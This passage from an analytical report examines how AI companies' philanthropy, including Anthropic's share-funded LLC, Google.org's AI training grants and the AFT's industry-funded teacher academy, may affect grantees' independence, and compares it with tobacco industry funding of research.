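Anthropic chose a limited liability company (LLC) over a charity for "adjustability between different forms of giving". Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, told Boston 25 News that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not. This matters for a fund that might compensate workers. A $70 billion payout would come to about $200 for each of 340 million Americans, or $70,000 for each of a million laid-off workers.

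Choosing that million would be difficult. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that research on cash transfers is encouraging but that "the harder challenge may be identifying who has been affected by AI." An employer that buys Claude and cuts ten clerks during a recession might have cut six of them anyway. If Anthropic writes the eligibility rules, it will also define which job losses count as harm from its own product.

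The company's control over the money is the main drawback of the LLC form. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, pointed out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* that an LLC doesn't have to give anything away. A private foundation with $70 billion would have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year. Wolfolds described the trade-off as one in which "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities, but it can decide how much detail to include.

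Dean added that Anthropic could take all the money back. Anthropic owns the whole fund, so it controls the shares until the fund sells them or gives them away. The company has little reason to take them back now, having raised about $117 billion from investors in November. But Zinner puts its contractual commitments falling due in the year after September 2026 at about $70.7 billion, almost exactly what the fund was worth at the IPO price. In a year when Anthropic could raise less from investors, the fund would be an obvious source of money, though taking it would badly embarrass the company.

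Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only once shares reach a public charity, which gives the company some reason to complete the gift. A private foundation might have been impractical because insiders' votes can count towards the 20% limit on a foundation's business holdings, and Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

Flexibility is a good enough reason to choose an LLC, but it doesn't justify the company keeping so much discretion. Anthropic could still pay individuals if the LLC's governing documents set a minimum payout, required a public list of grants, created a grants committee with an independent majority and banned the return of assets to the company.

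Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors, who assumed that their business skill would make them wise philanthropists. He wants the fund to support effective nonprofits that already exist, and told Boston 25 News that he was hopeful but would not get "too excited" before seeing evidence. Mittendorf called the announcement more an intention than an act. The shares have since been issued, but no charity or worker has yet received anything.

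### When the grant budget follows the share price

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and closed the next day at $88.91. The value of the fund's holding fell from about $94 billion to $75 billion over the two days, a loss about 95 times the size of Anthropic's research fund.

Suppose the fund decides to pay out 5% of $75 billion each year, or $3.75 billion, and a law that slows the sale of AI to employers would cut Anthropic's share price by 20%. The law would then leave the fund with $750 million less to give each year. A charity that receives $5 million a year could expect to lose $1 million of it, so it would have a financial reason not to campaign for the law, even if nobody at Anthropic would hold the campaign against it.

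This incentive is weak for a single charity, for the same reason Mancur Olson gave to explain why people don't pay for shared benefits. If the charity's testimony raised the law's chance of passing by one in a thousand, its expected loss through the share price would be $1,000 a year. The fear that Anthropic might cancel the whole $5 million should matter far more. The share price would matter more to a national federation whose support could decide the vote, especially if many of its members also had grants from the fund. Wolfolds warns of a slower effect, that nonprofits tend to "reorient their programs toward where the money is".

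Tying the fund to the share price could also hedge against job losses. If Claude replaced many workers, Anthropic's profits and share price would probably rise, and the fund would have more money when those workers needed it. The hedge would fail if a competitor's AI replaced most of the workers instead. It would also fail if AI shares crashed and set off a recession, because the fund would shrink as unemployment rose. Selling some shares early and holding safer assets would help with both problems.

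Recipients may struggle to find other donors to spread their risk, because so much new philanthropic money depends on Anthropic. Its founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price according to Pollard, although Mint notes that the pledges are not binding. The company also matches employees' donations of shares, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. In October it transferred about 28 million shares to settle a $2 billion match, according to a calculation from the prospectus in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

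A policy institute might receive grants from the fund, two founders and 20 employees. It would then be much harder for any one donor to silence the institute than if it relied on the fund alone. But all 23 donors would have less to give if Anthropic's shares fell, and the institute's own recommendations could cause such a fall. Adding the OpenAI Foundation as a donor would help only if the two companies' valuations didn't fall together. If the institute received donated shares, it could reduce this risk by selling them at once and spending the proceeds over several years.

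## Google.org's grants for AI job training

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, pays mainly for short AI courses that reach very many people. Since 2025 it has also paid for training in the trades that build data centres, including apprenticeships. Research on job training suggests that apprenticeships are more likely than short courses to raise wages, but Google also has a more direct commercial interest in the apprenticeships it funds.

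### The AI Opportunity Fund

In 2024 Google.org launched a $75 million AI Opportunity Fund to teach more than one million Americans "essential AI skills". Google wanted to reach rural and underserved workers, public employees, students and teachers, small businesses and nonprofits. Google.org also set up a €15 million fund for Europe and a $15 million fund for Asia and the Pacific. It later added $10 million to the Asia-Pacific fund.

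Google.org's targets imply very different amounts of money per person:

| Programme | Money | Target | Money per trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | $75 million | 1,000,000 people | $75 |
| Europe, 2024 | €15 million | 20,000 people | €750 |
| Asia-Pacific, both phases | $25 million | 720,000 workers | $35 |
| American manufacturing, 2026 | $10 million | 40,000 workers | $250 |
| American skilled trades, 2026 | $50 million | 300,000 workers | $167 |

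The European figure is probably so high because that fund pays small groups to run their own classes, for about 250 people each on average. The Asia-Pacific figure is an upper limit, since that money is also meant to help 100,000 small firms.

Several of the grants date from 2026. In March Google promised the European fund another $30 million, according to PYMNTS's *Google Debuts Program to Help Europeans Gain AI Skills* (2026). In April Google.org announced the manufacturing grant, and Anews' *Google funds worker training programs for AI economy* (2026) reported two more partnerships, one to reduce paperwork for rural healthcare providers and one to create apprenticeships at 100 companies. The trades grant came in June. In September Google.org committed $4 million to the nonprofit Digital Promise, which will train teachers through Google's own AI Educator Series, according to Johnson's *Expanding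 free AI training for educators* (2026).

The American fund has probably grown beyond its original $75 million. At that size, the trades and manufacturing grants, together with the $10 million that Google.org gave in 2025 to train nonprofit staff, would leave only $5 million for all other recipients.

### From Google.org to a trainee

Google.org's money is easiest to trace in Europe, where it funded the Centre for Public Impact, a nonprofit that works with governments. According to the centre's *Google.org AI Opportunity Fund*, the centre designed the fund, ran the open call, chose the recipients and distributes the money. It picked 80 organisations from more than 400 applicants. One was the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, which planned to train 200 people in and around Grimsby, a deindustrialised port town.

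The centre gives the local institute cash and foundational courses designed by Google and outside partners, which the institute adapts for people in Grimsby. A trainee there might never deal with Google but would learn partly from material that Google wrote.

In the United States, Google.org funds national organisations such as Goodwill Industries, a charity with a branch within ten miles of most Americans. These organisations may use Google AI Essentials, an online course that Google calls "product agnostic". The course takes less than ten hours and costs $49 on the course website Coursera, but nonprofits can offer it free, according to *Google Announces a $75M AI Opportunity Fund and New Course* by IVMF, an institute for veterans that was one of the first grantees. The Manufacturing Institute depends more on Google's material. Fox Business' *Google partners on AI training for thousands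 of American manufacturing workers* reported that the institute will base its introductory course on Google's courses and write the advanced one itself.

Google also distributes its courses without going through a grantee. According to *10 states team up with Google on free AI training* (Gevelber, 2026), it arranged in November 2026 for libraries and colleges in ten states to offer its AI training and career certificates for free.

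AVPN, a network of social investors, runs the Asia-Pacific fund. It chose 49 local organisations for the first phase and 18 for the second, and AVPN (2026) promises them autonomy in meeting their communities' needs. According to *Preparing Asia Pacific's workforce for the AI future* (Gupta, 2025), a separate $2 million went to Infoxchange to train nonprofits, including on new features of Google's AI model, Gemini, so that part of the programme is not product-neutral.

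Letting an intermediary choose the recipients reduces Google's control over which groups grow. A training charity in Grimsby that criticised Google would mainly have to worry about what the Centre for Public Impact thought of it. But the intermediary still needs Google.org's next grant, and it may also advise governments. AVPN, for example, has written a toolkit for policymakers on AI training. The advice may be good, but an organisation that runs training programmes has a reason to recommend training over, say, longer unemployment benefits.

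Some recipients also take part in debates about AI policy. The European list includes STTK, a Finnish union confederation, and the Greater London Authority, a public body. San Francisco Foundation's *Google.org Announces $2M to SFF to Provide local Nonprofits with AI Skills* describes a grant to the foundation, which also led the petition against OpenAI's restructuring. Because Google competes with OpenAI, the foundation has a conflict of interest when it criticises OpenAI, though nothing suggests the grant influenced the petition.

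### What Google.org has measured

Google mostly publishes how many people enrol in training, rather than how many courses they complete, how many find jobs or how much their wages rise. Johnson (2026), in *Growing the next generation of American workers*, wrote that Google had provided more than $1 billion for training since 2022 and helped over 100 million people gain digital and AI skills, which is about $10 per person.

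*Powering a New Era of American Innovation*, by Google's executives (Porat, Kurian and colleagues, 2025), reports that the company had trained more than 12 million Americans since 2017 and issued 400,000 certificates in the United States, or about one for every 30 people trained. The 12 million figure doesn't show how many people finished a course, and the certificate count doesn't give a completion rate because much of the training didn't lead to a certificate.

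The most detailed figures come from Ateh (2026), in *Google.org Future of Work*, a review of five years of European grants for digital skills:

- Completion: 44% of people finished programmes run by INCO, a training organisation, when they also got support such as help with living costs. That was more than double the rate without such support.
- Jobs: a programme for mid-career workers run by the nonprofit Generation had an 83% job placement rate.
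- Wages: Ateh gives no figures.

These numbers come from surveys that Google.org ran or commissioned on programmes that predate the AI Opportunity Fund. For the fund itself, Google's announcements mostly give targets. Grow with Google's *Expanding economic opportunities for everyone* reports that more than 70% of graduates of the longer Career Certificates had a new job, promotion, raise or similar outcome within six months. That figure counts a 1% raise the same as a doubling of pay.

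It also counts only graduates. As an illustration using percentages from two different programmes, if 44% of the people who started a course finished it and 83% of those found work, only 37% of starters would have done both. None of these figures has a comparison group.

### What randomised trials of training found

Randomised trials provide that comparison. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four trials of sectoral programmes, which train people for particular jobs in an industry that is hiring. The trials covered eight programmes and 6,465 people, most of them on low incomes and without degrees. Staff screened the applicants, and places were then offered at random to those who were eligible. The researchers compared everyone offered a place with everyone refused one, so the results weren't inflated by leaving out dropouts.

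| Trial | Training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | 2–32 weeks, for jobs in IT, health care, manufacturing and other fields | 14% | 12% after about six years |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three programmes) | Mostly short courses for IT, health care, construction and manufacturing | 29% | No later data |
| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, for ages 18–24 | 39% | 34% in year 5 |
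| Project Quest | One to three years at a community college, mainly for health care | Slight loss, as most were still studying | 15% in year 11 |

These are among the largest gains that any American training programme has shown in a trial, and unlike most earlier gains they lasted. But results varied a lot between providers. Per Scholas, which trains people for IT jobs in New York, raised second-year earnings by 35% in one trial and 26% in another. Over five years, its participants earned an average of $28,661 more than they otherwise would have. Another New York provider, St. Nick's Alliance, had almost no effect, although its training cost more ($7,527 per person, against $4,459 at Per Scholas, after subtracting the cost of similar services for the control group).

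The gains came mainly from better jobs rather than higher employment. WorkAdvance raised employment by only about five percentage points in the second year, and that effect later faded while the earnings gain persisted. Year Up raised the share of people working for at least $15 an hour from 15% to 46%. Job placement rates like Google.org's 83% would therefore not capture most of these programmes' value.

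All the WorkAdvance providers combined screening, preparation for work, training for a specific occupation, help with finding a job and support afterwards. Because people got the whole package or none of it, the trial can't show exactly how much each part mattered. But two providers began by placing people in jobs quickly and later shifted to training them first. The change in results led Katz and colleagues to think that training was crucial and that screening and placement alone did not produce the gains.

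Employers may provide too little training in widely useful skills because a worker they pay to train could leave for a competitor. A charity can fill this gap and vouch for applicants whom well-paying employers would otherwise overlook.

Some trainees may have taken jobs from other people, but Katz and colleagues point to a French experiment in which job-search help displaced other job seekers only where unemployment was high. Sectoral programmes reduce this risk by choosing industries that are short of workers. This would be harder if AI weakened demand across many industries at once.

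### Whether a ten-hour course could do the same

AI Essentials lacks most of the features these programmes shared. It has no entry requirements, does not prepare people for a particular occupation and is not tied to an employer. A local group could add some of these features, as Generation and INCO did in their own programmes, but $75 per person wouldn't pay for much of that.

The argument about employers losing trained workers applies to AI skills, since someone who learns to use a chatbot well can take that skill to another employer. But a certificate helps a job applicant stand out only if most other applicants don't have one, and Google.org wants a million people to complete this kind of training. Any benefit would therefore have to come mostly from people doing their work better.

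A course this cheap would pay for itself if it raised earnings by $75 in total, but no realistic trial could detect so small a gain. If annual earnings have a standard deviation of about $15,000, researchers would need roughly 640,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a $75 difference, compared with about 3,600 for a $1,000 difference.

A gain of $1,000 is a 5% raise for someone earning $20,000, and it would be easy to test for. Google.org could offer a course to half of 7,200 applicants straight away and to the rest a year later, and compare the two groups' earnings in state records. At $75 a person, training the first half would cost $270,000. Anthropic plans to fund much larger and more expensive trials of retraining. If Google.org's trial showed no gain in earnings, the courses might still be useful as general education, but nobody should count them as an answer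 to job losses.

The older trials may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Year Up and Per Scholas, which had some of the largest effects, train people for entry-level jobs in IT and, in Year Up's case, business and finance. AI companies expect to automate a lot of that work, though electrical work looks safer for now.

### The electricians' grant

The electrical training ALLIANCE is a joint body of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) and the National Electrical Contractors Association (NECA), the employers' group. It has nearly 300 training centres and a five-year apprenticeship. In early 2025 Google.org gave it a grant that IBEW puts at $15.75 million, though AIwire's *AI Jobs Expand* (2025) reported $10 million. It is due to receive about $20 million more from the 2026 trades grant.

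The first grant was meant to help train 100,000 existing electricians and 30,000 new apprentices over five years. Apprentices take AI Essentials, and the new lessons also cover tools such as cameras that detect wiring mistakes before the walls go up. The apprenticeship is much closer to a sectoral programme than a ten-hour course is, because it lasts years, it leads to a recognised qualification, and employers help run it. Katz and colleagues did not review a trial of this apprenticeship, so the comparison gives reason for optimism but not an estimate of the gain.

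Google.org pays for only a small part of the training. Even if all $15.75 million had gone to the 30,000 new apprentices, it would have come to $525 each. NECA (2026) reported 1,533 more apprentices in 2025 than in 2024. The number of apprentices would probably have risen even without Google's money, because demand for electricians was at a record high.

Google needs these workers. Porat and colleagues wrote that a shortage of electricians "may constrain" building AI infrastructure, and cited an estimate that data centres and factories would need 130,000 more by 2030. Google announced the first grant in *Investing in workforce, energy infrastructure and the policies needed*, with 15 policy proposals that included faster permits for power lines and nuclear plants. The 2026 grant came with eight more proposals on workforce policy, according to Axios' *Google launches $50 million skilled worker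 initiative* (2026). IBEW's construction director, Matt Paules, said the union works with Google to identify upcoming projects early and make sure they have enough workers.

None of this makes the grant bad for electricians. Their union would want data centres even without Google.org's money, because building them employs its members. A union official who testifies in favour of a new data centre is therefore probably giving the union's honest view. Meta has gone further than Google in treating training as recruitment. Its new $115 million academy guarantees graduates a job, according to Outlook Business' *Google, Meta Pour Millions Into AI Workforce Training*.

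The conflict of interest arises where Google's interests differ from those of electricians, as they do on pay. If a larger supply of electricians held wages down by $1 an hour for 130,000 full-time workers, the companies that hire them would save about $260 million a year, roughly seven times the two grants combined. Google would get only part of that saving, but the electricians would bear all of the loss. The union therefore has to judge how many apprentices to train while its training partner accepts money from a company that benefits when more are trained.

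An apprentice who starts in 2026 will qualify in 2031, after the period that the 130,000 estimate covers. If data centre construction slows by then, Google can stop building, but the apprentice will be competing with a record number of other new electricians. The skills would still be useful elsewhere, so lower pay is a greater risk than wasted training.

Licensing is a third example. Porat and colleagues want states to review their licensing rules for electricians and recognise more of each other's licences. This would help electricians who travel to large building sites, but could hurt those whose state's strict rules keep out competitors. The union might reasonably support or oppose the proposal. If it supports it while its training body depends on Google.org, outsiders will find it harder to trust its reasons.

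The grants probably don't give Google much power over the union, though. IBEW has more than 900,000 members and retirees, so the two grants come to about $40 per person, and the money goes to the training body, not the union itself. A union funded by dues can withstand losing a patron much better than the citizen groups Jack Walker studied. Office workers may have more reason to worry. They might want the wider labour movement to campaign for slower adoption of AI, and the building trades have a strong reason of their own to disagree.

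### Grants to think tanks and economists

Google launched the Digital Futures Project in 2023 to support "independent thinkers" on AI. In April 2026 Google.org added $15 million for think tanks and universities, bringing the total to over $35 million, according to *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026). The first round must therefore have been about $20 million. Researchers in that round studied cyber threats, "innovation-friendly guardrails" and how AI could help workers "from farmers to scientists".

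The new round has three themes: work and the economy, innovation and infrastructure, and security and governance. The first covers AI's effects on labour markets, which could include job losses, and the policies needed to "maximize workforce opportunity". The second covers the energy needed to "power AI leadership". These descriptions rest on the assumption that countries should want more AI and build the infrastructure for it. A researcher could still use such a grant to study whether data centres raise household electricity bills, and publication of such a study would be good evidence of independence.

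Johnson names four of the new recipients but doesn't give their individual sums or projects, so readers can't tell from the announcement which recipients are studying job losses and which are studying how to build power plants faster. One of the four is American Compass, a conservative think tank that is often critical of big business, so Google did not fund only groups likely to agree with it.

On the day of the announcement, Google also convened officials, companies and civil-society groups in Washington to discuss AI and work. Anews, citing Axios, reported that Google was seeking to influence how policymakers approach AI and jobs before they settle on a framework. Google's head economist, Fabien Curto Millet, told Axios that the effect on jobs depends on choices that companies and governments make now. That view is sensible, and it gives legislators a reason to seek some advice from people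 who are not paid by AI companies.

The Urban Institute, one of the four named recipients of Google.org's grants, is also helping to run the commission on job disruption that OpenAI funds. Having a second funder does little to protect its independence on questions where Google and OpenAI want the same thing, such as whether states should let them build data centres faster.

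## The teachers' union academy paid for by AI companies

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, announced that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay for a National Academy for AI Instruction. Like the electricians' union, the AFT is funded by members' dues and could manage without the companies' money. Over the following year it became much more critical of AI companies but continued to promote the academy they fund.

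### Who pays and who writes the courses

The companies pledged $23 million over five years, Klein reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (2025). *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (OpenAI, 2025) puts OpenAI's share at $10 million, with $8 million in cash and $2 million in in-kind support such as engineering help and computing access. The New York Times reported at the launch that Microsoft would give $12.5 million over the five years and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. A public record of what the companies have paid so far is hard to find.

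The academy aims to train 400,000 educators by 2030, about one in ten American teachers. The funding works out at $57.50 per teacher, or $2.30 per pupil in a class of 25. Google.org's figure is $75 per trainee. The academy will first serve AFT members who work in schools, and K-12 Dive reported that it would later open to all educators.

The union controls the courses, at least formally. The AFT's executive council resolved in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction* that the AFT would remain the academy's "lead educational voice" and that educators would be well represented on the academy's decision-making bodies. The council adopted the resolution on 22 July 2025, six weeks after the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, signed the agreement with OpenAI's Sam Altman.

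In May 2026 Weingarten said that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*). She has an interest in saying so, but she attacked the companies on other grounds at the same event. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) found that teachers run the training, with limited support from the developers.

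The companies can still affect what the academy teaches, because they supply the tools, and their support is more useful for courses on using AI than for courses on when not to use it. OpenAI promised course developers early access to its technology and credits for building classroom software. At a session in March 2026, teachers learned to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, and a Microsoft employee explained why agents might make fewer mistakes than ordinary chatbots.

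### What difference dues make

Local branches have paid the national union $20.43 per member per month since September 2025, according to convention papers from the AFT (2026). If they paid the full rate for all of the nearly 1.9 million members, the union would receive about $466 million a year. The true figure is probably much lower, because unions usually charge less for retirees and part-time staff. But even half of $466 million would be about 50 times the $4.6 million a year that the companies pledged on average.

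For the 2026 convention, the union's leaders proposed raising the monthly rate by 25 cents. If every member counted in full, the increase would bring in $5.7 million a year, more than the companies' whole contribution. The AFT could therefore pay for the academy itself if its members thought it was worth 25 cents a month.

Members also have more at stake in AI policy than the grant is worth. The companies' money comes to about $2.40 per member per year. A contract clause that saved 100 teaching posts at $70,000 each would be worth $7 million a year to the teachers who kept them. A union that gave up such clauses to protect the grant would leave its members worse off.

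Unlike a food bank's clients, union delegates can punish leaders who make bad deals. But the threat to Weingarten seems modest in practice. Delegates elected her to a tenth two-year term in July 2026, and the AFT has no term limits, as Sparks reported in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026).

Dues protect the academy much less than they protect the union. If the companies stopped paying, the AFT would lose perhaps 1–2% of its income, but the academy would have to shrink or find another funder. The academy's staff therefore have more reason than the union's to avoid offending the companies. A union president who has staked their reputation on the academy may feel some of the same pressure.

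The features that make a union independent also make it attractive to donors. Weingarten expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" in 2026, so the AFT's branches can shape how school districts use it. Many teachers also trust the union, and they are potential customers. Anthropic's Claude for Teachers is free for at least this year, according to Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026). If Anthropic starts charging for it, teachers who rely on it may ask their districts to pay.

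### The case for taking the money, and the objections

In an email to AFT members on launch day, Weingarten argued that AI was already in schools and that teachers should shape its use before others imposed it on them. The union also felt it couldn't wait for the government, and Weingarten wrote that "no one is going to help us but us." The Trump administration was hostile to public education, and Republicans in Congress had just tried to impose a ten-year block on AI regulation.

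This is a good argument for training teachers, but a weaker one for letting AI companies pay, given what union dues could raise. The better reason to involve the companies is that they can offer things dues can't easily buy, such as engineers' time and regular contact with the people who design the products.

Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, in *An Uncomfortable Union*, compare the arrangement to the tobacco company Philip Morris funding courses on treating nicotine addiction. The comparison is a bit unfair, since chatbots may help teachers plan better lessons, while cigarettes have little benefit. They also believe that the AI companies ultimately want to replace teachers, and that concern doesn't depend on the comparison. A union that expects to bargain over which tasks AI may take from its members has a conflict of interest when companies selling AI fund its training body.

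The Washington Teachers' Union, the AFT's branch in the capital, made a similar objection in a resolution submitted to the AFT's July 2026 convention (AFT, *2026 Committee Reports Volume One*, 2026). The branch complained that the AFT had grown too close to companies whose "thinly veiled sales pitches" were damaging its credibility and "making it harder to demand strict regulations". It wanted the AFT to call for a block on AI use until such regulations were in place.

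Delegates do not seem to have voted on that resolution. The committee in charge instead recommended a broader one from the executive council, and under the convention's procedure that recommendation ruled out two rival resolutions on AI. The committee's chair also sat on the council, as did several other committee chairs.

AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* includes a promise, missing from the council's draft, to defend workers who refuse to use unsafe or untested AI. The wording closely follows a rival resolution from the union's Illinois federation. The final text does not address the Washington branch's complaint about the companies. The council had endorsed the academy a year earlier, so it may simply have disagreed with the complaint, but the academy also gave it more reason to resist this criticism than any other.

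Teachers who attend the training still seem to have reservations about AI. *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?* (Shen, 2026) reports that teachers at an academy workshop in May 2026 said AI was promising for planning lessons but worried about its effect on students' thinking. Sari Beth Rosenberg, a New York history teacher, shares that worry but thinks teachers "need to work with these companies" because students will use AI anyway.

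### The union's positions before and after

If the money had bought favourable treatment, the AFT's public positions should have softened after July 2025. They became tougher.

| Issue | 2024 to July 2025 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students' use of AI | Possible benefits, such as personalised teaching, if there are guardrails | No student-facing AI in elementary schools, strict limits for older students |
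| Companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships | Not mentioned in the resolution founding the academy | A ban until at least age 16 |
| AI laws | Against a ten-year block on regulation; for guardrails in state and local law | Strong federal, state and local regulation |
| Taxes on AI companies | Not mentioned in the resolution founding the academy | A "substantial" tax on technology companies and AI profits |
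| Teachers' use of AI | Training through the academy | Training through the academy, with a right to refuse unsafe or untested AI |

The two entries marked "not mentioned" are weak evidence about the union's earlier views, because a resolution about a training centre needn't cover taxes. But the union's tone clearly changed. In 2024 delegates stressed equitable access to AI and the "democratization of technological benefits" in a resolution that Tony Picciano reproduced on a City University of New York blog. By May 2026 Weingarten was calling classroom technology "a huge experiment on kids".

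The union's position on state AI laws has changed less. In the same email that announced the companies' money, it opposed the attempt to block those laws, and its 2026 resolution supports regulation at every level of government. In September 2026, Weingarten was still urging officials to make safety as important as innovation, in AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026).

The union still supports the academy, which fits awkwardly with its other demands. In 2026 the AFT called for the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers. It also called for AI research free of industry funding, in a resolution where it promised to promote the academy, which AI developers pay for.

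Given this record, it is very unlikely that the grant bought the union's silence. We can't rule out that the grant had some effect, because nobody knows what the AFT would have done without it. The union might have taken up the Washington branch's call for a block on AI. Other events could also have led the union to take tougher positions. For example, by May 2026 at least 38 states had restricted or banned phones in schools, and Weingarten cited teachers' reports that students were more engaged as a result.

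The earlier period isn't a clean baseline either, because Microsoft had been working with the AFT through a wider labour agreement since December 2023. Even the 2024 resolution came after the union had begun to cooperate with one of its later funders. The larger National Education Association may not be a clean comparison over the same years, since Cherkin and Champney criticise that union too for getting close to technology companies.

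The funding could also influence the AFT in ways that are harder to detect. The union's strictest demands concern products for children, while it encourages teachers, the customers the academy reaches, to use AI with training. The companies would probably prefer this position to a campaign against AI in all school work. But teachers have their own reasons to support it, since AI can save them time on planning and paperwork.

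### A privacy standard that the academy has to enforce

The union has also won agreements on AI products for schools from two of its funders. Microsoft was the first to sign a binding agreement with the academy, on 9 September 2026, after what the AFT (2026) called months of intense negotiations. Anthropic followed on 10 November (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). OpenAI, which calls itself the academy's founding partner, was still negotiating.

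The main rule in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) bars companies from training AI models on student or teacher data, except for narrow safety purposes. Microsoft must also report data breaches within 72 hours and may not offer students companion chatbots, as Sparks reported in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (2026). If Microsoft breaks the terms, it is liable for breach of contract, according to Engadget's *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union* (2026).

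The standard has some large gaps. It covers only products designed mainly for education, so it doesn't protect students who use a general-purpose chatbot for homework. Companies may use anonymised usage records to improve their products, though not to train generative models. Districts must also ask for the terms in future contracts. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, objected in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* that this puts an unfair burden on schools. He also thinks the agreement avoids the question of whether student-facing AI belongs in schools at all.

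The academy's role creates a further conflict of interest. The academy could end Microsoft's participation if Microsoft seriously breached the standard and failed to fix the problem, but Microsoft is its largest funder. Each agreement lasts two years, so the academy will have to negotiate renewals in 2028, while the companies' five-year pledge is still running. Districts have a good reason to put the terms in their own contracts, because a district that has done this doesn't have the same conflict.

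The standard could also help some of the academy's funders commercially. The AFT wants schools to shut out any provider that won't meet its standards, and it has no agreement with Google or Meta. If states adopted such a rule, Microsoft and Anthropic would have an advantage over Google and Meta until those two met the standards. OpenAI also funds the academy but would be at the same disadvantage as Google, so the rule wouldn't simply reward companies for their funding.

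Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York City branch, helped negotiate the agreements, and the branch is the academy's founding educational partner. But he supports the city's one-year ban on most students' use of AI, and wants trained teachers to examine the products before anyone considers lifting it. The ban limits what the academy's funders can sell in the country's largest school district, so his support for it is better evidence of independence than general criticism of the industry.

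### How many teachers it has reached

The academy was due to start teaching in New York in autumn 2025, but Education Week described a session of about 50 teachers on 18 March 2026 as its first. To train 400,000 people between then and the end of 2030, the academy would need to reach about 7,000 a month, or 140 sessions of that size. It will have to rely heavily on online courses and on participants who then train their colleagues.

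A published total of teachers trained is hard to find, as is any evaluation of whether the training changes how they teach.

### Microsoft's earlier agreement with the AFL-CIO

In December 2023, Microsoft made an agreement with the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, which includes the AFT. The announcement included no grant, but the agreement shows what else a union can ask an AI company for. Microsoft promised to brief labour leaders on AI, to take workers' views into account when developing it, and to work with the federation on policies for workers' skills. It also agreed on a framework for staying neutral if its own employees wanted to join one of the federation's unions.

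An employer's neutrality can be worth a lot to a union, because companies often campaign hard against organising drives. It also affects independence differently from a grant, because if Microsoft employees join a union, their dues give it income that Microsoft can't decline to renew. The academy's budget depends on whether the companies are willing to keep paying after 2030.

The 2023 agreement also carries some risk of influence. Even without being paid, a federation that works with Microsoft on skills policy may put more effort into training than into slowing the adoption of AI. Neutrality at Microsoft also does little for teachers, who work for school districts. For them, the closest equivalent is a contract that gives the union a say before a district adopts AI. The AFT's branch in St. Paul, Minnesota, didn't need an AI company's money to get language on AI into its contract.

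## Tobacco companies' payments to economists, unions and community groups

For much of the twentieth century, American cigarette companies gave money to scientists, economists, unions and civil-rights groups. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release their internal files, so researchers can now read what executives expected in return. Nobody outside an AI company can read the equivalent files about its grants.

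### Research on smoking and health

In January 1954, soon after scientists linked cigarettes to lung cancer, the leading American tobacco companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to help pay for research into tobacco and health, and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had persuaded the companies that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. The plan was to give more prominence to scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

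By the 1980s the dispute had widened to passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Industry ties still predicted the conclusion after adjusting for article quality, topic, year and peer review, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

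Reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties found no harm in 94% of cases, compared with 13% for other reviews, so they were about seven times as likely to do so. *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, in the British Medical Journal, reported that they were 88 times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for industry-linked reviews and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94, which adjustments lowered to 88. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, because only two of the industry-linked reviews disagreed with the industry.

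Even 16 would be a very strong association. The association doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. But three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so readers usually couldn't consider either possibility.

### What internal documents can prove

In 1998 the major cigarette companies settled a lawsuit by Minnesota and a health insurer, and then signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states. As a result, more than 40 million pages of internal documents went online. They include the files of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, which the agreement dissolved. *Buying Innocence by Association* (Levin, 1988) put the Institute's 1986 budget at more than $29 million.

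These files are good evidence of what the payments were meant to do, because an executive who told a colleague that a donation should win votes in Congress wasn't writing for the public and had little reason to invent the motive. The files are weaker evidence of what the payments achieved, because the Institute's staff had to justify their budget to the companies that paid it.

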